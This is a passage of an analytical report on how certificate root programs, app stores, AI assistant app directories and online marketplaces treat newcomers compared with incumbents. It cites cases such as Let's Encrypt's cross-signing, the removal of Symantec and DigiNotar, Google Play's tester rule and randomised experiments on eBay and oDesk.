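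Let's Encrypt's own root took much longer to become widely trusted. Mozilla accepted it in 2016, and Firefox 50 included it that November. By August 2018, nearly three years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and BlackBerry had accepted it too.

Even then the root was missing from devices that no longer received updates. In November 2020 Let's Encrypt warned that about a third of Android devices ran versions older than 7.1.1, which lacked ISRG Root X1. IdenTrust's root would expire in September 2021, and sites using Let's Encrypt would then show errors on those phones. In December 2020 IdenTrust agreed to provide another signature, valid until September 2024. This signature still worked after IdenTrust's root expired because old Android versions do not check a root's expiry date. By 2023 about 94% of Android devices had ISRG Root X1, and Let's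 Encrypt let the arrangement lapse the next year, after relying on IdenTrust for at least some visitors for almost nine years.

That help removed two barriers. The root programs' review took up to three years, and distribution took several more, because nobody can add a root to a phone whose maker has stopped updating it. Let's Encrypt still had to pass audits and run secure systems, but it didn't have to do so for years without users.

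Without another authority's signature, every major browser would have rejected Let's Encrypt's certificates at launch in December 2015. A year later, only new copies of Firefox would have accepted them, so few shops would have used them. In 2020, about a third of Android devices would still have rejected certificates that relied on the new root alone. Let's Encrypt might have avoided failure by finding another signer or buying an existing root, but a free service that few sites could use for three years would have struggled to keep its sponsors and would have had little real-world use to show the root programs.

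Hurst calls Let's Encrypt the largest CA on the web. In 2025, W3Techs, which surveys popular websites, found that more than half of the sites whose issuer it could identify used Let's Encrypt. According to a November 2026 notice carried by Newsroom America, Let's Encrypt had served 750 million websites in 12 years.

IdenTrust's vouching helped Let's Encrypt, but few newcomers could expect the same treatment. Let's Encrypt had a browser maker among its founders, and IdenTrust had little to lose from free website certificates because its business centred on identity credentials for banks and governments. A CA that made its money selling website certificates would have had good reason to refuse.

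Members of Chrome's program must now notify Google at least three weeks before cross-signing a CA that is not in the store, and must get its express approval. Some control of this kind is necessary, since the store's review would be pointless if members could cross-sign anyone. But Google owns a large CA itself, so it can now block competitors both from joining the store and from being cross-signed by a member.

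A new CA can also buy a trusted root from an established one. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which is setting up its own CA, agreed to buy keys for trusted roots from GlobalSign, an established CA. The purchase would make Cloudflare's certificates work on old phones and other devices that no longer get updates. Google did much the same with two GlobalSign roots before it announced its own CA in 2017. Like a company that sends its mail through an established service, the newcomer pays to use another organization's track record, but few newcomers can afford a root. Google also tells members of its root program not to assume that trust is transferable, and it may require a new application after a sale.

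Mozilla suggests a cheaper option to applicants: operating under a CA already in the store. The newcomer's customers get certificates that browsers accept, but the newcomer depends on a competitor's permission for as long as the arrangement lasts. DigiCert, one of the oldest CAs, has none of these difficulties when it introduces a root. Some older systems may lack the new root, so DigiCert gives customers a version signed by its own earlier root.

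### Who loses a place

A root program's caution protects users only if the program also removes established CAs for misconduct. The best-known cases suggest that browser makers do this, but more slowly for large CAs.

| CA | What went wrong | What browser makers did |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Intruders issued 531 fraudulent certificates; the company kept quiet for weeks | Removed it within days |
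| Comodo, 2011 | An intruder issued nine fraudulent certificates through a partner's account; the company reported it promptly | Blocked the nine and kept the CA |
| Symantec, 2017 | Years of improperly issued certificates | Phased it out by October 2018, 19 months after Google's first proposal |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated compliance failures | Chrome refused certificates issued after 11 November, with four and a half months' notice |
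| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated compliance failures | Chrome refused certificates issued after 31 July, with two months' notice |

Somebody used a fraudulent certificate from DigiNotar, a Dutch company, to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar was bankrupt by late September 2011. Comodo, one of the largest CAs in the world, survived. But the two cases differ in far more than size. DigiNotar lost control of its systems, could not say with confidence what the intruders had issued, and hid the break-in. Comodo caught the intruder quickly and could list every bad certificate. A browser maker that ignored size could also have decided to drop DigiNotar and keep Comodo.

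Symantec's size clearly affected how browsers treated it. In March 2017, Google's engineers proposed phasing out trust in Symantec's certificates after concluding that the company had failed to supervise partners that issued certificates in its name. They noted that its certificates had made up about 30% of all valid ones in early 2015, and gave the risk of breaking sites as a reason to act gradually. This gave customers time to move and Symantec time to sell the business to DigiCert, which it did before the phase-out finished.

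DigiNotar was small but had some protection of the same kind. Mozilla at first kept trusting the certificates DigiNotar had issued under the Dutch government's root, but stopped a few days later when more evidence of the breach emerged. A CA gets more time when its removal would harm more people, and that number tends to grow with the CA's size.

Browser makers can now remove CAs of any size more gently. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, records certificates with a timestamp, so Chrome can refuse a CA's new certificates while still accepting those logged before a cutoff. The Chrome team used this method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing compliance failures, broken promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2025). Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* treats these removals as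 the latest in a series in which some CAs fail to learn that they must provide more value than risk. Existing customers of both companies kept their certificates until expiry, as Entrust's had. Entrust, the larger CA, got about twice as much notice, but three cases are too few to show that its size was the reason.

In 2026 Google began enforcing its rule against roots that serve several purposes, which affected a large CA and a small one quite differently. DigiCert lost three roots in Chrome because they had also supported certificates for signing software. It had newer roots ready and will keep its two "G5" roots when the limit of two takes effect. Firmaprofesional, a small Spanish CA, found seven certificates that broke the same rule. It had no spare root and decided not to apply for a replacement, and Chrome's cutoff for its hierarchy was 30 September 2026.

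A compromise does not always put a whole CA at risk either. In December 2026, Google's Chrome security pages listed a notice about protecting users from the intermediate certificates of eight subordinate CAs of eMudhra, an Indian CA. A security researcher had reported that the private keys of those subordinate CAs were compromised.

### Too large to remove

*Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (Arnbak, Asghari and colleagues, 2014) argued that the biggest CAs had become too big to fail, since three companies, Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo, issued about three-quarters of the certificates on public web servers. A browser that dropped one of them would have broken a large part of the web, and its users would probably have blamed the browser.

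This evidence shows that removal would have been disruptive, but not that browser makers treated a large CA more leniently than a small one for the same fault. Showing that would require matched cases, and few exist. Google began to phase out Symantec three years later, so "too big to remove quickly" fits the record better than "too big to remove".

Even a delay distorts competition, because site owners who worry about a CA being suddenly removed have a reason to buy from the largest one, regardless of its conduct. Every such purchase makes that CA harder to remove.

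Let's Encrypt shows that a successful newcomer gains this protection too. In February 2020 it found that a software bug had caused it to skip a required check on about three million certificates. Industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million and left more than a million in place, because revoking them would have broken working websites. No browser maker removed it. Four years later, slow revocation of more than 26,000 faulty certificates was among the complaints against Entrust. Let's Encrypt had disclosed its bug at once and had a far better record, so the comparison doesn't prove favouritism, but it does suggest that a CA whose certificates are widely used can miss a deadline for a reason that a small CA could seldom give.

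Smaller lapses are common even among the best-run CAs. According to an incident report by aaron (2026), Let's Encrypt missed a June 2026 deadline for adding a sentence to its policy documents, although its staff had been tracking the requirement.

Size does not protect CAs from every rule. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject certificates issued under any CA that uses P-256, a common type of key. By Hurst's count, about 23% of unexpired certificates depend on such a CA, and Google's own CA accounts for 15.2 of those percentage points. Let's Encrypt is unaffected because its comparable intermediates use a larger key. Google thus gave 102 days' notice of a rule that affects its own CA most. This is reassuring about how Google handles technical rules, but the rule expels no CA, and the affected ones can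 issue replacements from other keys.

### Chrome's quantum-safe start

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures that certificates now use. Signatures that would resist it are much larger, and sending several of them at the start of every connection would slow the web down. Google's solution is the Merkle Tree Certificate. A CA arranges a large batch of certificates, potentially millions, in a tree of cryptographic hashes and signs only the top of the tree, rather than each certificate. The browser then needs only a short proof that a site's certificate belongs to the tree. Issuing a certificate this way also adds it to a public record, whereas today separate transparency logs have to do this afterwards.

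Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (27 February 2026) describes which CAs can issue the new certificates first. In the first quarter of 2027, Google intends to invite organisations that had at least one transparency log with "usable" status in Chrome before 1 February 2026. Other CAs will have to wait for a new root store, planned for the third quarter. Google says it chose log operators because they have already shown that they can run dependable services at global scale, and because the new certificates work much like the logs.

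Both reasons are sound. A CA of the new kind has to keep a public log available at all times, so experience with logs is more relevant than a general reputation or a long presence in the root store. The choice does not simply favour old CAs, either, because an established CA that has never run a log must wait with the newcomers. *First External Operators Apply to Chrome's Post-Quantum Certificate Test Program* (Ivezic, 2026) describes TrustAsia, a Shanghai CA that entered Chrome's root store only in mid-2025 but is eligible because it has run logs that Chrome recognises since 2021. Cloudflare also runs logs, and it plans to issue the new certificates in the first quarter of 2027 while its applications to the four main root programs are still pending.

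Still, several of the largest CAs benefit. Google's list of logs that expired in 2025 includes ones run by DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt and Google itself. The cutoff fell 26 days before the announcement, so nobody could qualify by responding to it. Setting the date in the past stops organisations from rushing out poor logs to qualify, but it also excludes a competent operator that would have been ready by 2027.

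Google has a better test available. Clements (2026) explains in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome will monitor participants in a trial of the new system and expects their servers to be available at least 99% of the time over 30 days. A capable newcomer could demonstrate that in a month, but Google opened the trial only to organisations that already run a root or a log in Chrome. This is stricter than caution requires, because Google has said that trial keys will never be valid for ordinary users, so admitting newcomers would not have put those users at risk. It would have taken staff time, which may be scarce on such a tight schedule.

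The value of the head start depends on what happens after the third quarter. If Google keeps to its timetable, the excluded CAs lose about six months, and websites that renew their certificates automatically can change CA fairly easily. If the second stage is delayed, the first group could become the default suppliers for the whole web.

Google has outlined how later applicants could build a record before becoming CAs. They could run mirrors, which keep independent copies of other CAs' logs, or monitor whether CAs properly check control of website names. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, says that parties other than CAs are welcome to run mirrors too. A newcomer could therefore prove its reliability without being able to issue certificates. The work is unpaid, but everyone else can use the results, unlike the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model,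 which veterans collect by cheating beginners.

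## App stores: review, seniority rules and the new directories for AI assistants

Apple's App Store took on more than 306,000 new developers in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), while Chrome's root program has 43 members. An app store can admit so many developers because it inspects each app before publishing it, so it needs to know less about the developer. A bad app also harms only the people who install it, whereas a rogue certificate authority endangers everyone. Even so, both big stores have had rules that depend on when a developer joined or how many users it already has.

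### How an app gets through review

To sell an iPhone app, a developer joins Apple's developer program, which costs $99 a year, and uploads the app with its description and screenshots. Apple's software checks the app for malicious patterns and similarity to other apps. Human reviewers then check it against Apple's guidelines, and Apple approves or rejects it. A rejected developer can fix the problem and resubmit. Apple also reviews updates. Choicely's *How long does app review take* reports that Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in under 24 hours but gives no separate times for new apps and updates.

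Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* contains these totals.

| Apple, 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 | |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 | 23.0% of those reviewed |
| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 | 18.5% of those rejected |
| Appeals against removal of an app | 26,305 | |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 | 1.6% of appeals |
| Appeals against closure of a developer account | 10,127 | |
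| Accounts restored on appeal | 499 | 4.9% of appeals |

An app may go through review several times before it passes, so the first rate describes submissions, not apps. Apple cited its performance guidelines, which cover problems like crashes and unfinished apps, in about 1.35 million rejections, and its safety guidelines in about 151,000. So much of what review catches is poor workmanship, which a capable newcomer can fix.

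Of 9.1 million submissions, Apple rejected over 1.2 million new apps and nearly 800,000 updates. These numbers do not show that newcomers fare worse, because Apple does not say how many of the submissions were new apps, and an established developer can also submit a new app.

The appeal figures are also hard to interpret. Apple says success rates are low because most contested removals and closures involve fraud or illegality. That is plausible, since fraud accounted for all but 333 of the 193,035 accounts Apple closed. But an appeals team that rarely admitted mistakes would produce the same figures, and only an outside recheck of a sample could show which explanation is right. In the EU, developers can also use a complaints system required by a separate regulation. It received 48 complaints in the year to July 2025, and Apple took just under four days on average to process them, according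 to Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*.

Google Play, the main Android store, follows a similar sequence. The developer fills in forms about the app's content and audience, then releases it to testers or the public. According to Google's *Publish your app*, a developer can respond to a rejection by fixing the app or appealing. If Google removes a published app, the developer can restore it with a compliant update, but a suspended app returns only after a successful appeal. Google warns that multiple rejections may lead to suspension, so beginners can't safely use review to find their bugs.

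Google blocked more than 1.75 million apps that broke its policies in 2025 and banned over 80,000 developer accounts. It gave no total for submissions alongside those figures, so readers can't use them to calculate a rejection rate to compare with Apple's.

Some rules apply to everyone but burden small developers more. In the EU, developers who count as traders must share a phone number and address on their store page, as MacRumors' *Developers Now Required to Share Phone Number and Address* (2024) reported. A company can give its office address, while someone working alone may have only a home address. Other rules help small developers or count against old apps. Apple takes a lower commission from developers in its small business program, and in 2025 it removed 72,271 apps as part of its continuing removal of outdated ones.

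### Google Play's rules for newer accounts

Google announced in November 2023 that developers with new personal accounts would have to test an app with at least 20 people for two weeks before applying to publish it, which Google (2023) presented as a way to raise quality. Independent developers complained, and Google later cut the number to 12, as Android Authority reported. Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts* still requires those testers to have been enrolled for the preceding 14 days without a break. The developer then answers questions about the test and waits for Google's decision, which usually takes up to seven days. The app must also pass ordinary review, so a first release can easily take four weeks.

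Recruiting exactly 12 testers is risky because all of them have to stay for the fortnight. If each tester has a 5% chance of dropping out, the developer has only a 54% chance of keeping all 12. Recruiting 15 raises the chance of keeping at least 12 to over 99%. Google suggests asking friends, family and colleagues, which is easier for a well-connected developer, so the test partly measures how many people the developer knows.

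Google's evidence for the rule was that apps using its testing tools had three times the installs and user engagement of apps that didn't. Careful and well-funded developers are more likely to test, so the comparison is weak evidence of what happens when Google forces everyone else to do it. Testing before release is still sensible, and two weeks is a reasonable wait for an app that may handle people's photos or bank details.

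Google's testing rule applies to personal accounts created after 13 November 2023, and Google has set no date or achievement that ends it. A developer who joined on 14 November and has behaved well for three years must still run the test for a new app, while one who joined on 13 November and has never published anything is exempt. This is a clear case of incumbency bias, because the exemption depends on when the account was created rather than on the developer's record. A rule aimed at inexperience would stop applying after a developer's first successful release.

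Google's longer review for some developers makes better use of a track record. In April 2019, Google (2019) said it would spend "days, not weeks" reviewing apps from developers without a track record, to check them more thoroughly and make fewer mistakes about accounts. An Android team member said reviews for established developers were still "quite fast", according to 9to5Google. The rule was less precise in practice. In *Google warns developers that all new apps require three days for approval* (August 2019), the interactive fiction publisher Choice of Games complained that its new app faced the delay even though it had been on the store since 2010, and that it learned this only after submitting the app.

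Google still reviews some developer accounts for longer, and the time it recommends allowing has grown from at least three days to at least a week. Its *Control when app changes are reviewed and published* gives new accounts as an example, with processing times of up to seven days, or longer in exceptional cases. Google does not specify when an account stops being new. Runway's *Play Store review times* shows an average of about 45 minutes in July among customers of Runway, which sells software for managing app releases. Their slowest review took four days and two hours. These customers are hardly typical, and the figures do not separate old accounts from new, so the gap between 45 minutes and a week only roughly indicates how much time seniority may save.

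A delay of this length seems proportionate. A new developer loses days once or a few times, and the extra scrutiny can expose a bad app before anyone installs it. The delay is a bigger problem for an app that needs frequent fixes, because Google may move it to the back of the queue if the developer submits another change during review.

### The case for screening newcomers

App stores have good reason to expect trouble from new accounts. In 2025 Apple rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments as fraudulent, about 45 for every 100 new developers it accepted. It also closed 193,000 accounts, even though ordinary members had paid the annual fee. A fee of that size evidently doesn't keep fraudsters out, a problem with entry fees that Friedman and Resnick foresaw.

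Fraudsters also fake reputations. In 2025 Apple processed 1.3 billion ratings and reviews, blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ones, and kept about 11,500 deceptive apps off its charts. Without such policing, honest newcomers would compete with people who can quickly buy a good reputation.

But Apple's figures weaken the case for relying on seniority. It removed nearly 59,000 apps that became fraudulent after passing review as ordinary games or utilities. Earlier approval did not protect against these developers, so continuing to check apps may matter as much as being careful about which ones to admit. Apple has also handled a surge in submissions, which it attributes to AI development tools, without requiring new individual developers to find a dozen testers.

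Google credits its testing rule, identity checks and automatic checks before review with closing off routes for bad actors. These measures operated at the same time, along with better detection software, so the total number of blocked apps cannot show how much the testing rule contributed. Comparing accounts created just before and just after 13 November 2023 would be a fairer test, since they differ in little except whether the testing rule applies to them.

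### Android developer verification

Google is extending identity checks beyond its own store. Android phones have long allowed "sideloading", or installing apps from outside an official store. Under Android developer verification, developers must prove their identity to Google and register their apps, or Google-certified phones will no longer install those apps in the normal way. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Google, *Android developer verification*). It will reach the rest of the world from January 2027, starting with seven distributors that include Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and Xiaomi, before spreading over several months to every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*).

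The direct cost of registration is small. Google's *Frequently asked questions* lists a one-off price of $25 for a full account outside Google Play, and Google says that registering an app takes under ten minutes. Students and hobbyists can use a free account without showing identification, but can share their apps with at most 50 devices, a limit Google recently raised from 20. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through a separate procedure, which Google designed to be harder for scammers to talk people through.

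Verification authenticates developers, and it requires the same proof from a company founded last week as from one founded in 2008. It does favour developers already on Google Play in one respect, since Google registers 99% of the apps there automatically, while developers outside must register their own. Registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, but the remainder includes the small projects most likely to depend on anonymity or informal sharing.

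Forsythe (2026), writing for Google in *Android developer verification*, justified the program by saying that Google's analysis had found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. This is good evidence that sideloading is riskier, but weaker evidence that identity checks will fix the problem, because Google Play also reviews the apps themselves, and Apple closes large numbers of fraudulent accounts every year despite knowing who its developers claim to be.

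Keep Android Open, a campaign against the program, objects that developers will need Google's permission to share software on a platform that Google advertised as open. It cites the fee, the government identification and the requirement to declare every app in advance. Its claim that the change will block all unregistered apps is out of date, because the procedure for experienced users still allows them. Its concern about control still holds, because Google competes with Samsung's and Xiaomi's stores and will now decide which developers can distribute apps through those stores without extra obstacles.

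Verification should also let Google demand less from newcomers in other ways. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers have to accept worse treatment at first only because cheats can return under new names. A government identity is much harder to replace than an email address, so someone banned from Google Play can't so easily come back as a beginner. Google still keeps the 12-tester rule for personal accounts, so an honest new developer must both verify their identity and recruit testers to make up for having no track record.

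### Apple's conditions for leaving its store

Apple allowed no general alternative to its app store on iPhones until the EU's Digital Markets Act forced a change. The act requires the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open parts of their systems to competitors. In 2024 Apple began to let some developers offer apps to EU users from their own websites, an option it calls Web Distribution.

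Apple's *Getting started with Web Distribution in the EU* originally required a developer to be established in the EU, or to have a subsidiary there, and to have spent two continuous years in good standing in Apple's program. The developer also needed an app with more than a million first-time installs in the EU in the previous calendar year. Kowatek's *Apple to allow iOS app installs from websites* (2024) reported Apple's estimate that fewer than 1% of developers met the install threshold.

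A new company could not meet these conditions, however safe its app was. Until 2024, iPhone users in the EU could generally get apps only from Apple's store, so in practice a developer had to succeed there before it could leave. The threshold was also the point above which Apple charged its Core Technology Fee of €0.50 per install. An app with 1.5 million installs in a year therefore cost its developer €250,000, unless Apple granted an exemption, as it did to developers with no revenue.

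Apple replaced the threshold and the fee on 1 October 2026. Its *Web Distribution in the EU* now lists seven criteria, and an organisation needs to meet only one.

| Criterion | Prospects for a company in its first year |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit, school or government body with an Apple fee waiver | Good, if it is one of these |
| Low or below-average risk score from Dun & Bradstreet, a business rating firm | Uncertain, since the score is itself a kind of record |
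| Listing on a recognised stock exchange, directly or through its corporate group | Poor, unless a listed company owns it |
| Any amount of funding from a venture capital firm on approved lists | Good for the well connected |
| Letter of credit for $1 million, kept for at least six months after launch | Good for the wealthy |
| Clean financial audit in the past three years | Fair, once it has accounts to audit |
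| Two years' good standing and an app with a million installs worldwide | None |

The rule is much better for newcomers now that seniority is optional. The audit is the most accessible route for an ordinary company, because Apple says it will not assess the company's financial position or the value of its assets. Money and connections now partly replace age, since a venture capital firm in effect vouches for the companies it funds and the letter of credit works like a deposit. A solo developer without investors, or a volunteer group that has not registered as a nonprofit, may still not qualify by any route.

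Apple argues that nobody takes responsibility for a website as a store operator does for a store, so a bad developer could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. This is a reason to require someone whom Apple and the courts can find and hold responsible, and an audit or a deposit serves that purpose better than popularity does. Apple also inspects every app before installation, wherever users get it. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes this inspection, called notarization, as a baseline check for malware, serious faults and fraud. Notarization also applied under the old rule, so the million-install threshold added little that users needed.

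Apple also has a financial interest in where developers sell. It charges 26% on most digital sales through its own payment system in EU apps, or 15% for small developers and some others, but 5% on sales in apps from outside its store. Apple therefore gives up between €10 and €21 per €100 of sales when a developer paying either of the higher rates leaves its store. This is a reason to want someone else to examine the old conditions, though it does not prove that Apple wrote them to keep developers in.

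### What regulators and courts have decided

Apple (2026) said on 18 August that it had worked with the European Commission on the new terms, and that these resolved their disagreements over business terms and alternative distribution. Sixteen months earlier, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from pointing users to cheaper offers outside the store, and had given it 60 days to make changes (Fortune, 2025). The restrictions behind the fine applied to old and new developers alike, while the easing of the install threshold came out of the wider negotiations.

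American courts have reached mixed conclusions about Apple's and Google's control of their app stores. Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, sued both companies in 2020. In 2021 a federal judge accepted that security was a legitimate reason for Apple to control how iPhone apps reach users and rejected most of Epic's claims, but ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways of paying. In April 2025 the same judge found that Apple had wilfully disobeyed the order. In the Google case, a jury found in 2023 that the company had unlawfully maintained a monopoly over Android app distribution, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

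Both suits were about fees and exclusivity, and neither court had to decide whether a store may favour older developers. The suits still matter to newcomers, because a developer refused by one store can apply elsewhere only if there is another store.

Alternative distribution does not help when Apple objects to an app under its baseline rules. MacRumors also reported that Apple had pulled Anything, an app that lets people build other apps by describing them to an AI. Apple told Anything's co-founder that the app broke guideline 2.5.2, which restricts apps from downloading or running code that changes what they do. Apple's notarization rules also forbid apps to download executable code, so moving to a website in the EU might not have kept Anything available.

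The rule has a serious purpose, since reviewers cannot inspect code that does not yet exist. It applies regardless of age, but it mainly burdens a new type of company. Apple sells no app-building service of this kind in its store, but it supplies Xcode, the standard tool for making iPhone apps, so it has a stake in how people build them. One removal is not enough to show that Apple applied the rule unfairly.

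### Being listed and being found

An app that passes review joins more than two million others in Apple's store. In an average week of 2025, about 164,000 apps, or roughly 7.6% of the store, appeared in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches. Over the whole year the number was about 1.37 million, so the set of visible apps changes a good deal. Apple does not break these figures down by app age, and they include apps that people searched for by name.

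In *The Impact of Bestseller Rank on Demand*, Carare (2012) estimated how an app's rank among the top 100 paid apps in Apple's store affected demand for it the next day. The average consumer would pay about $4.50 more for the top-ranked app than for the same app unranked. This advantage fell steeply further down the list but remained significant over roughly the first half. Because sales raise an app's rank and a higher rank brings more sales, an established app has an advantage over an equally good newcomer. The store was much smaller at the time of the study, so the size of the effect may have changed.

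Even a requirement that ignores seniority can discourage entry. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. About a third of apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the EU's data protection law took effect. That law imposed far more work than a two-week test does, so the figures can't be used to estimate the effect of Google's rule. They do suggest that counting the bad apps a rule blocks isn't enough to judge it, because the count leaves out the honest apps that people decided not to make.

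### The directories in ChatGPT and Claude

AI assistants now have their own app directories. Apps in ChatGPT and connectors in Claude, which both rely on the Model Context Protocol, let the assistant use outside services during a conversation, for example to search for a hotel or edit a design. These directories determine which services an assistant's users can easily reach, whereas Cloudflare's directory helps websites decide which bots may visit.

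OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT in October 2025 with a few chosen partners, including Booking.com, Canva, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow. It opened submissions to other developers that December. Developers had to verify their identity as a person or a business, publish a privacy policy and give reviewers a working login. A startup could supply all of these in its first week. But the launch partners were already famous, and their apps had been available to ChatGPT's users for more than two months before anyone else could apply.

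Anthropic opened its connector directory in July 2025. Developers had to provide a privacy policy, a support contact, a test account with sample data and at least three examples of the connector in use. They also had to label each tool as read-only or as able to change or delete information. These requirements relate closely to the risk, because whoever made it, a connector that can delete a customer's files deserves more scrutiny than one that looks up the weather.

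Neither company set a minimum age or number of users for applicants, so in this respect both started out more open than Apple was under its original rule for websites. Refusal was also less final than on an iPhone outside the EU, because Claude users could add an unlisted connector by entering its web address, and ChatGPT offered a developer mode for the same purpose. Most people will never do either, so a directory listing is still very valuable.

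Ranking leaves more room for incumbency bias. OpenAI said at launch that apps meeting higher standards of design and functionality might get more prominence, both in the directory and in conversations. A small newcomer could meet these quality standards, but polished design costs money, and OpenAI decides what counts as good. Ranking matters more in a conversation than in a list of search results, because an assistant may suggest only one app and the user may never learn about the others.

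## Online marketplaces: experiments on sellers and workers without reviews

Nobody seems to have tested whether the same email reaches more inboxes from an old domain than from a new one. Researchers have run a similar experiment on eBay, selling postcards from established and new accounts, and an economist paid for hundreds of newcomers' first jobs on a marketplace for remote work and tracked what happened next. These studies give the best available evidence on how much sellers and workers lose by not having a track record, because they assigned track records at random.

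### One dealer, eight names

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) described the first randomised field experiment on an internet reputation system. Coauthor John Swanson sold vintage postcards through an account with more than 2,000 net positive ratings. He opened seven new accounts with no feedback and sorted his stock into 200 pairs of similar lots. One lot from each pair was randomly assigned to the old account and the other to a new one.

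The accounts used slightly different page layouts but gave the same information, and the two lots of a pair went on sale in different weeks so that bidders wouldn't notice the pairing. Swanson answered questions, packed and shipped the same way under every name. He discarded two pairs because of a pricing mistake, leaving 198.

The old account sold 63% of its lots, and the new accounts sold 56% of theirs. Allowing for the unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay the old account 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a typical lot. The same person provided the same service under all eight names, so this gap fits the definition of incumbency bias. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1% to 19%. Some of the gap may come from loyal customers, since people who had left feedback for the old account before the experiment made up 17% of its bidders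 and 11% of the new accounts' bidders.

eBay's records offer rough evidence that strangers were riskier than established sellers, but not by nearly enough to justify a discount of 8.1%. In a 1999 sample, 0.71% of sales by sellers with five to 20 positive ratings and no complaints led to a neutral or negative rating, compared with none of 658 sales by sellers with at least 500 positive ratings. If every complaint meant that the buyer lost the whole price, a discount of about 0.7% would cover the risk. Only about half of buyers left feedback, so the true complaint rate might be twice as high, which would raise that discount to about 1.4%.

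This comparison suggests, but does not prove, that buyers penalized newcomers several times more than their risk justified. Sellers with no ratings may have been riskier than those with five, and a bad purchase wastes time as well as money. Resnick and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the market rewarded reputation too much or too little.

The new accounts each collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings during the 12 weeks, but their disadvantage did not shrink measurably. Buyers seem to have given even a dozen good reviews little weight.

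Buyers were wary of new sellers as a group but did little to tell good ones from bad. In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two complaints on each. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair listed by these accounts and the other by new accounts with clean records. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the others sold 14, with no significant difference in price. Buyers were ignoring a useful warning, since in the 1999 data a single earlier complaint against a seller with a short record raised the chance of another problem from 0.71% to 2.5%. Resnick and colleagues think most buyers looked only at the total score beside the listing and never opened the detailed feedback.

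### What one job is worth

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) tested whether a first job could help workers without reviews get hired again. Pallais invited low-paid data-entry workers on oDesk, a marketplace for remote work that later became Upwork, to apply for a ten-hour job copying census records into a spreadsheet. Of the 3,767 people who applied asking for $3 an hour or less, Pallais hired 952 at random and kept the other 2,815 as a comparison group. About three-quarters of those hired had never had a job on the site.

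Pallais rated the workers from one to five on their speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions, and scaled the ratings to match the generous ratings usual on oDesk. Half of the workers could receive only a bland, pleasant comment. The other half, if they earned at least a four, received a comment that also described how they did on each measure.

| Over the next two months | Not hired | Hired, bland comment | Hired, detailed comment |
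|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who found other work | 12% | 30% | No significant difference from bland |
| Newcomers' average earnings | $10 | $27 | No significant difference from bland |
| Experienced workers who found other work | 55% | 53% | 69% |
| Experienced workers' average earnings | $121 | $101 | $187 |

One short job with an ordinary rating nearly tripled newcomers' earnings. It had no measurable effect on workers who already had a record, as one would expect if the rating worked by giving employers new information. Only the detailed comments helped experienced workers. Before the experiment, 64% of low-wage data-entry workers had a perfect five, so employers learned very little from one more.

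Pallais found evidence that neither practice nor the mere fact of being hired explained the benefit. The average hire worked only 7.6 hours and received no training. Other employers could see immediately that a worker had been hired, but couldn't see the rating for another nine to 11 days. The hired workers found no more work than the comparison group during the first week, but found more in the week after the ratings appeared.

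Information also hurt some workers. Among those rated four or five, a comment showing that they had missed the deadline reduced their later earnings by about $35 over two months, while one showing that they had met it raised them by about $24. A marketplace that tests newcomers will therefore reveal that some perform poorly, which is part of why testing is useful to buyers.

Buyers had reason to be reluctant, since about 18% of the people Pallais hired never returned the file or logged any time, and 30% of those who did return it got more than a third of the cells wrong. Still, the hiring seems to have paid for itself across the whole market. Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each worker, and the hired workers' extra earnings reached about $20 each after two months and $66 after six.

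Those gains could have come at the expense of other workers, so Pallais compared 74 job categories, some of which the experiment had affected far more than others. Employment rose in the more affected categories by about 950 hours a week in total, close to the 1,010 extra hours the hired workers put in, so they displaced few others. Over six months this added about $52,000 to workers' earnings and $2,800 to employers' profits. Even on the most cautious assumptions, the net gain was more than $2,700 after subtracting the value of everyone's time, including the hours spent on the test jobs, whose output had no use.

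This welfare estimate is weaker than the results for individual workers because the affected job categories were not chosen at random. It assumes that the categories would otherwise have followed their earlier trends. Average pay in the affected categories also fell by about 22 cents an hour relative to the others, mainly in data entry. Workers who already had good records were probably somewhat worse off once employers discovered more people like them.

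### Why buyers leave testing to others

Pallais argues that employers on oDesk test too few newcomers, even if testing is worth more than it costs. The employer who hires a newcomer pays for the test, but other employers can also use the result.

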